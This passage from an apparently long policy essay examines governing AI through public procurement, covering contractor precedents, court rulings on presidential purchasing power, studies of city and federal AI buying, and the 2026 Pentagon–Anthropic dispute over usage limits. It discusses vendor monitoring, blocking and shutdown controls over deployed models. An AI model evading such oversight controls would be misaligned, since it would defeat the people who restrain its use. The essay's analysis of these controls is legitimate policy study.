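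Amano-Patiño and her colleagues blame weak enforcement. The compliance office lost 28 percent of its staff between 2001 and 2010. Kurtulus had found that contractors pulled ahead of other firms fastest in the 1970s and early 1980s, and that progress slowed after the Reagan administration cut back enforcement. This suggests that enforcement mattered, although other things changed in those years too. The contract terms stayed much the same throughout, so I expect their effect to depend heavily on whether anyone checks compliance.

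None of this measures market spillover in the usual sense. Miller's result comes closest, because companies kept their new practices when no contract required them, but those companies had once been contractors. He and Kurtulus both used firms without contracts as a comparison group. If the rule had also changed hiring at those firms, the measured effect would have been smaller.

There is better evidence that private firms follow a government's example. Zhang, in *Regulatory Spillover and Workplace Racial Inequality*, studied state bans on affirmative action in the public sector, using data on 11,311 firms from 1985 to 2015. After a ban, growth in the proportion of Black managers slowed by more than half at private firms headquartered in the state. The slowdown was mostly at firms with politically conservative chief executives. No contract term was involved, so a government's example may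 matter even without one, though firms seem to have followed it mainly where their leaders already agreed.

### Section 508 and the problem of checking

Under Section 508, the U.S. Access Board, a small federal agency, writes the accessibility standards for technology that federal agencies buy, build or use. For websites and software, the standards largely adopt the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, a voluntary international standard. For instance, images need text descriptions that a screen reader can read aloud, and text must stand out clearly from its background.

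A vendor usually provides an accessibility conformance report, which lists each standard and whether the product supports it fully, partly or not at all. The vendor typically writes the report itself, using a template from an industry association. An agency can use these reports to compare products before buying, and should then test the product it receives.

The argument for market spillover is that a company would rather maintain one version of its product than two. This is plausible, and universities and state governments do ask vendors for the same kind of report. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement in commercial software came from federal purchasing, because the web guidelines would exist without Section 508 and companies also face lawsuits under the Americans with Disabilities Act.

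The federal figures cover only the government's own technology, so they can't settle the matter, but they do show how well the rule works there. GSA's *FY 2025 Section 508 Assessment Report* drew on responses from 212 agencies and parts of agencies. Only 37 percent of the most-viewed public web pages, 37 percent of the most-viewed public documents and 45 percent of videos fully met the standards. The average conformance score was 1.96 out of 5. GSA warns against comparing these results with earlier years because it changed the questions and fewer agencies responded.

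Many of those pages are the agencies' own work, so vendors are only partly to blame. The findings on purchasing are more useful here. Agencies scored 3.44 out of 5 for including accessibility in their purchases but only 2.00 for testing and fixing problems. Fewer than 30 percent almost always verified that the products they received met the standards, and about half did not routinely test their technology. The U.S. Access Board's *General Services Administration Publishes Annual Governmentwide Section 508 Assessment* (2026) states that the government still falls short of its legal obligations.

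This result is discouraging for AI contracts. Anyone with the right software can check whether an image has a text description. It is much harder to check whether a language model is accurate or treats different groups of people fairly, and the model may change after the agency has tested it.

### One of them was a statute

Because Section 508 is an act of Congress, it shows that a legislature can regulate through purchasing, which few people doubt, but it is little evidence of what purchasing can do when the legislature has not acted. GSA asks Congress to strengthen enforcement of the law.

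Executive Order 11246 is the closer parallel, since a president created it alone. But Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 already outlawed employment discrimination by most private employers. The order added plans, audits and the threat of losing contracts to a duty Congress had largely established.

On January 21, 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 through Executive Order 14173. Contractors could keep following the old rules for 90 days, but the Labor Department stopped enforcing them almost at once and closed its open investigations under the revoked order.

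Most of the ban on discrimination survived because of Title VII, though the Congressional Research Service notes some gaps, including that Title VII does not cover employers with fewer than 15 workers. The main loss was the active part of the system, the yearly plans and reviews. If a future president revoked AI contract terms in the same way, no general federal AI statute would preserve the basic duty.

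Trump also kept the method of regulating contractors through contract terms. His order requires them to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate antidiscrimination law, and to agree that their compliance with that law is material to getting paid, which exposes them to suits under the False Claims Act. Anyone who regulates AI through executive contract terms should expect a later president to use those terms for other purposes.

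### How far a president can go alone

The stated purpose of the Procurement Act of 1949 is to give the government an "economical and efficient" system for buying things. The act lets the President prescribe policies he "considers necessary to carry out" the law, as long as they are consistent with it. Much of the litigation is about whether the statement of purpose itself gives the President any power.

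The broad reading comes from *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979). To fight inflation, President Carter had required companies seeking contracts worth more than $5 million to certify that they followed his otherwise voluntary limits on wage and price increases. Unions sued, but the full D.C. Circuit upheld the program. It found a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency because companies that held down their costs would probably charge the government less. The court took economy and efficiency to include the quality and suitability of what the government buys as well as its price. In 2003 the same court upheld an order that made contractors post notices telling workers about their rights over union dues, although the connection to efficient purchasing was weaker.

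In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order barring agencies from contracting with companies that permanently replaced striking workers. The National Labor Relations Act allows employers to hire permanent replacements, and the court held that a president cannot use purchasing to take away a right that another statute protects. The court considered the order regulation because it affected thousands of companies and millions of workers, and rejected the government's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers, like any other customer.

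Several courts read the act more narrowly when they reviewed President Biden's requirement that contractors' employees be vaccinated against COVID-19. The Sixth Circuit held in *Kentucky v. Biden* (2022) that the act's statement of purpose gives the President no power, so his policy must carry out an operative provision of the act. One Eleventh Circuit judge reasoned the same way. The Fifth Circuit also ruled against the mandate, but it relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires the executive to have clear permission from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political importance. The Ninth Circuit upheld the mandate in 2023 but vacated its ruling after Biden withdrew the requirement.

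The courts then split over Biden's $15 minimum wage for contractors' workers. In the Ninth Circuit's *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024), two of three judges held that the order exceeded the President's power. They adopted the Sixth Circuit's view of the purpose statement and found no working provision that authorized a minimum wage. Elsewhere in the act, Congress had specified when agencies should consider economy and efficiency, such as when deciding whether to keep their furniture when they move offices. Those instructions would have been pointless if the purpose statement already let the President order anything efficient. The judges also found the Labor Department's rule arbitrary because the department had not considered alternatives to $15.

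Three months later, the Fifth Circuit's *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025) upheld the same order. The act lets the President carry out "this subtitle", which includes the statement of purpose. On this reading, the President decides whether a policy is necessary, and a court asks only whether it is consistent with the act. Biden had said that better-paid workers are healthier, more productive and less likely to quit. That rationale satisfied either version of the nexus test that other courts had used, and the judges declined to consider whether he was right. The Labor Department had estimated that the rule would cost contractors $1.7 billion a year but had not estimated the savings.

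Trump revoked the $15 order in March 2025, weeks after his administration won the case defending it. The revocation left the Supreme Court little reason to settle the disagreement in those cases.

### Could a president dictate how a model behaves?

The government has a good argument that an order to buy only language models that meet some standard of behavior, as Executive Order 14319 requires with neutrality, is easier to justify than a minimum wage, because the standard concerns the product itself. An agency that pays for answers cares whether they are accurate, and quality and suitability were among the considerations that *Kahn* recognized. Even on the Ninth Circuit's reading, the President could say that he is directing how agencies use the buying powers that Congress gave them, since deciding what to ask for is part of buying.

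A challenger would examine how the standard helps the agency's work. Political neutrality matters in a model that drafts public guidance, but it is hard to see how it helps one that sorts invoices. If a term makes the product worse, as Tillipman feared GSA's draft ban on refusals would, the connection to efficiency is even weaker. The Fifth Circuit would probably leave that judgment to the President, but a court that applied the nexus test more strictly might not.

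A challenger could also use *Reich* by finding a conflicting statute, most likely the 1994 commercial-buying law behind FAR Part 12. A developer whose model reaches the government only through another company's product could cite *Liberty Mutual*, but its case would be weaker than the insurers' because the agency is using the developer's model.

I think the government would usually win a challenge to a standard that covers only the models agencies use. An order meant to reform the whole AI market would be harder to defend, because it would look much more like the one in *Reich*, which the court treated as regulation. Government lawyers therefore have good reason to describe AI terms as ordinary purchasing, while people who want purchasing to replace legislation hope those terms will change the wider market.

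The government can choose what speech it pays for, but under a 2013 Supreme Court decision it cannot use its funding to control what a recipient says outside the funded program. In February 2026 the Fourth Circuit considered the certification on diversity programs in Executive Order 14173, in an opinion that the U.S. Department of Justice (2026) sent to another court. The judges had "some pause" because the certification covers all of a contractor's programs, including those without federal money. They still rejected a general challenge because companies only have to certify that they obey existing law. A company could sue if officials misread that law when enforcing the certification. An AI clause would therefore be safest if it covered only the version of a model that the government uses, and most vulnerable if it dictated the political content of the version sold to the public. Scholars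 disagree about whether a model's output is protected speech. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), argue that it generally is, because of the rights of the companies that make the models and the people who use them. Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024), argues that nobody is speaking when a model generates text, which would leave developers with a much weaker objection.

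## What happens when governments rely on AI contracts?

Even where the law allows AI terms in contracts, the terms have no effect unless officials use them, understand the answers they get and act when a vendor falls short. In 2018, Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman tested whether officials understand those answers by sending 42 open-records requests to state and local agencies about six predictive programs. They wanted to learn what policy judgments the software contained, but in almost every case they could not find out. Summarizing the study in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) note that the agencies consistently lacked basic information, such as which data the vendor had used to train the system.

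Brauneis and Goodman found that trade secrecy was a problem, but a bigger one was that agencies often had no useful records to release. Records requests only produce what somebody wrote down, so some officials may have known more than their files showed. The study also predates language models.

### Purchases that never reach a negotiation

For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees in seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. Five of the cities could not build AI themselves. Three had already changed how they buy AI, for instance by adding questions to solicitations or terms to contracts.

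Many purchases bypass these changes. Cities let employees buy cheap things with a government card, on the theory that a small purchase carries a small risk. Suppose the limit is $10,000 and a child welfare office buys 30 chatbot subscriptions at $20 a month. The yearly cost is $7,200, so nobody writes a solicitation or negotiates a contract. The office accepts the vendor's standard terms, even if caseworkers later use the chatbot to summarize the files of families under investigation.

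Free and donated tools can also enter a city government without review. One IT director told the researchers that his city knew little about purchases below its limit and had little control over them. He recalled an employee who used a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information to the vendor. Another city sends even donated tools through a central review, so the gap is avoidable. Cities can also join another government's existing contract, and they often do so without renegotiating its terms.

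In ordinary procurement, cities had to sign contracts before they could try AI systems, because vendors kept the systems behind a paywall. This would make it hard to follow the AI Now Institute's procedure, in which an agency assesses a system before signing. After harms appeared in use, three employees regretted the terms they had negotiated. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

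Three cities set up a separate AI review, run by IT staff, that can cover free and cheap tools. This review works best where every technology purchase already goes through one system, which was uncommon.

Johnson and her colleagues found their participants through personal contacts, and the sample leans toward large cities. They did not interview vendors or residents. Their interviews explain how AI bypasses purchasing rules, but they can't show how often.

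### What vendors disclose when a city asks

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 mostly state and local public bodies, has written the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for vendors on topics like training data and performance. Kuehnert and colleagues scored 39 completed forms on a three-point scale and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors were best at describing what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score for this. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, with answers such as "collected with proprietary methods". The answers about performance were as bad. Twenty-one forms reported no results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. No vendor reported a result on a publicly available dataset, so a buyer could not use the forms to compare two products. When asked about performance,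 one vendor reported how much time its customers saved on writing reports.

One reason is that the coalition publishes forms in a searchable registry, which vendors use for advertising. The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete and leaves each government to judge the quality of the answers. This suggests that the vendor-written impact statements Coglianese and Lampmann proposed may not work well, although a contract could at least make the answers compulsory and treat a false one as a breach.

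The scores measure how much a vendor disclosed, and a detailed answer may still be untrue. Vendors may also say more in private. One city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the answer against it. Kuehnert and her colleagues therefore see the form as a way to start a conversation, and think agencies should back it up with testing or outside review. They worked closely with the coalition throughout, which makes their unflattering results more believable.

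### The federal government's own purchases

Federal agencies have more money and lawyers than cities, but they report similar problems. In *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined 13 AI purchases at the Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs departments and the General Services Administration. It read 44 contracts and agreements signed between 2018 and early 2025 and interviewed officials at the Commerce Department.

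Officials at all five agencies had difficulty getting technical experts. A Veterans Affairs team struggled to write criteria for choosing between vendors, and Rubenstein's plan for competition over risk depends on this step. An office at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) was short of time, so it ordered software through an existing contract and could not require the vendor to test it after the award. Another FEMA program could not share damage assessments with state and federal partners because its contract had not secured the necessary data rights. GSA bought maintenance software and received a chatbot it had not requested.

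Delay is a serious problem too. Veterans Affairs leaders told GAO that a contract under the FAR can take two years, by which time the technology is no longer new. Goodwin and Salem's proposed return to slower, negotiated purchasing would have to overcome this delay.

GAO also found that none of the four buying agencies systematically recorded what it had learned from its AI purchases, so one office could easily repeat another's mistake. All four agreed to start keeping such records. GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, and its results do not generalize to all federal AI buying. The contracts also predate the "unbiased AI" terms and GSA's clause, so the review can't show whether those rules work.

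### Can a buying office restrain its own department?

In *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Albert Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, calls the belief that governments can regulate AI by buying it responsibly a "regulatory hallucination". Better forms and more training would not satisfy him. He wrote mainly about the United Kingdom, where the government had put off AI legislation and relied on guidance instead.

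His argument begins with the buying office, which belongs to the department that wants the AI. Its job is to get the department what it needs, but under regulation by contract it must also restrain the department, sometimes by refusing the purchase. The office also lacks the expertise to set technical standards, so it borrows them from industry, and vendors end up supplying the standards the office uses to judge them.

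The American interviews support the point about standards. Sales representatives taught many city employees what AI could do and what might go wrong. One city bought a chatbot without ever discussing with the vendor whether it might give false answers. These studies contain less evidence for the conflict of interest. City staff mostly described purchases they had not known about or did not understand, rather than purchases they had wanted to stop but couldn't.

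Sanchez-Graells would have an independent regulator oversee departments' use of AI. The regulator could refuse a system without answering to the officials who wanted it, and it could bring scarce experts together. It could also cover free tools and donations, since its authority would not depend on a purchase. But a regulator with binding powers over departments needs legislation, so his proposal does not offer a way around a legislature that will not act.

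### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

The conflict that Sanchez-Graells describes became public in 2026, because the US Defense Department both used an AI system and wrote the terms for its use. The vendor, Anthropic, insisted on limits that the government wanted to remove, whereas supporters of regulation by contract usually expect the government to impose limits on vendors.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the history. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon wanted to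 put Claude on a new platform, GenAI.mil, and told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

*Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman 2026) explains that in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo requiring "any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services within 180 days. Hegseth also told the department to use models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. GSA's March draft, which included a ban on refusals, would have applied a similar demand to civilian agencies.

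Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet handle lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it was unhappy with Anthropic's terms.

The Pentagon held that military decisions belong to the government. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that a company may refuse the government's business but cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had proposed in December 2025 that the military call the company in real time to request an exception. Having to make such a call in combat would be a bad arrangement. This is the Pentagon's best argument, but it is an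 argument for choosing a different vendor, which the Pentagon was always free to do.

Hegseth went further on February 24, giving Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it didn't, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

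On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two statutes. One of them, section 3252 of Title 10, lets the secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert them. It does not authorize a ban at other agencies or on a contractor's unrelated business.

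### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon hours after Hegseth's announcement. The company accepted "any lawful use" and tied sensitive uses to existing law and Pentagon policy. After a public backlash, it added that the military would not "intentionally" use its system for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI also said the National Security Agency and other Pentagon intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use its services. It published only parts of the deal and did not say what type of contract it was.

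Tillipman thinks the main difference between the two companies' approaches is who interprets the limits. Anthropic wanted prohibitions of its own, while OpenAI referred to laws that the Pentagon interprets and applies. She also worries about the word "intentionally". Suppose an analyst asks the system to map a foreign official's contacts, and the answer includes a hundred Americans. If the contract does not define domestic surveillance, the Pentagon can say it never intended any.

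OpenAI relies more on technical controls. It says that its models run only in the cloud, that its own software monitors and can block their use, and that its staff with security clearances are involved. Anthropic had nothing comparable for the military version of Claude. The federal district court for the Northern District of California found that the company could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it was in place. Anthropic therefore had a stricter promise than OpenAI but lacked OpenAI's means of enforcing it.

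OpenAI's safeguards may not last. Nobody outside the deal knows whether the company or the Pentagon would prevail if OpenAI's software blocked a lawful use, and Hegseth's memo suggests that the Pentagon would expect to win. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees he hoped good models would make the government willing to tolerate the company's safeguards. He also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

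### Two courts, two results

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On August 27, the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and misused section 3252. The government conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. A day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

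The judgment did not give Anthropic a right to its terms. MeriTalk points out that the ruling does not require the Pentagon to keep using Claude, and that the department had finished about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one on September 25. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, she saw no evidence of malice by Anthropic at the argument in May and called the decision "a spectacular overreach". Katsas worried at that argument that the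 model was unpredictable.

If unpredictability were enough to make a company a supply chain risk, any developer of language models could be one. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, even though Congress's own words pointed to other threats. The technology trade association CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what could get them excluded.

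Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit for a rehearing on October 13, and the court had not decided by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, Anthropic has defeated one designation and remains subject to the other.

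### Tillipman's case against military AI policy by contract

Tillipman wrote in March, before any of these rulings, but her criticism applies whoever wins. A contract binds only its parties, so OpenAI's promise about surveillance does not bind xAI, and the Pentagon can give a task to whichever supplier has the fewest restrictions. Even a signed restriction may not apply where the military uses the model. Claude runs on classified networks through a system made by Palantir, so Anthropic's terms with Palantir may matter more than its agreement with the Pentagon.

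The government also interprets the limits on its own use of AI. When a contract permits any lawful use, the Pentagon decides what is lawful at the moment it acts, and often nobody else can challenge that decision. The Pentagon can also change its interpretation of surveillance law without changing the contract.

A company's remedies come too late to prevent the use it objects to. Under an ordinary federal contract, a company that disputes an order usually has to keep working and seek money afterwards. Many military AI deals are reportedly "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation and have only the dispute procedures that the parties negotiate. A company may be able to end its agreement, but by then the military has already used the system in the disputed way. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that if Anthropic tried to withdraw Claude, officials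 would use government powers to keep it until they had a replacement.

The litigation supports her point about timing. Anthropic waited six months for its judgment in California, and the case was about how the government punished the company. Neither court decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Still, military contracts are an extreme case, because the work is secret and judges are reluctant to interfere. A city that buys permitting software has far less power over its vendor and cannot threaten to invoke the Defense Production Act.

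### What better contracts could fix

People who want to keep using contracts reply that standard clauses help offices that lack expertise. The GovAI Coalition offers a ready-made addendum that requires vendors to plan for AI incidents, fix them and let the government monitor and audit performance. A small city can use it without hiring a specialist lawyer, although Johnson and colleagues found that most cities planned to adopt only the parts they considered most important. But a clause can't help when an employee buys a subscription with a card and accepts the vendor's terms.

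Pooled purchasing gives buyers more leverage and lets one skilled team negotiate for everyone. OMB told agencies in July 2025 to consolidate their buying through GSA, which reported government-wide agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the following month. Pooling also concentrates power. When the president turned against Anthropic, GSA announced it would immediately suspend the company's models for every agency using its USAi platform.

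Central testing is the best answer to the vague FactSheets because agencies would no longer have to take the vendor's word. The Commerce Department's testing center already assesses models and plans to develop methods that others can use. Agencies would still have to test each system on their own work, and keep testing it, because a model that does well in a general evaluation may do badly on disability claims.

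The most general reply is that weak contracts should be improved. Some of Tillipman's complaints are about drafting, which the parties could fix. They could define domestic surveillance to include foreseeable incidental results. They could also name a neutral person to settle disputes quickly and suspend a contested use in the meantime, so that remedies don't come too late. But the government has to agree to such terms, and the Pentagon chose to lose a supplier whose technology it valued rather than accept two restrictions. Standard clauses, pooled buying and central testing help an agency that wants limits and doesn't know how to get them, but they do little to constrain an agency that opposes limits.
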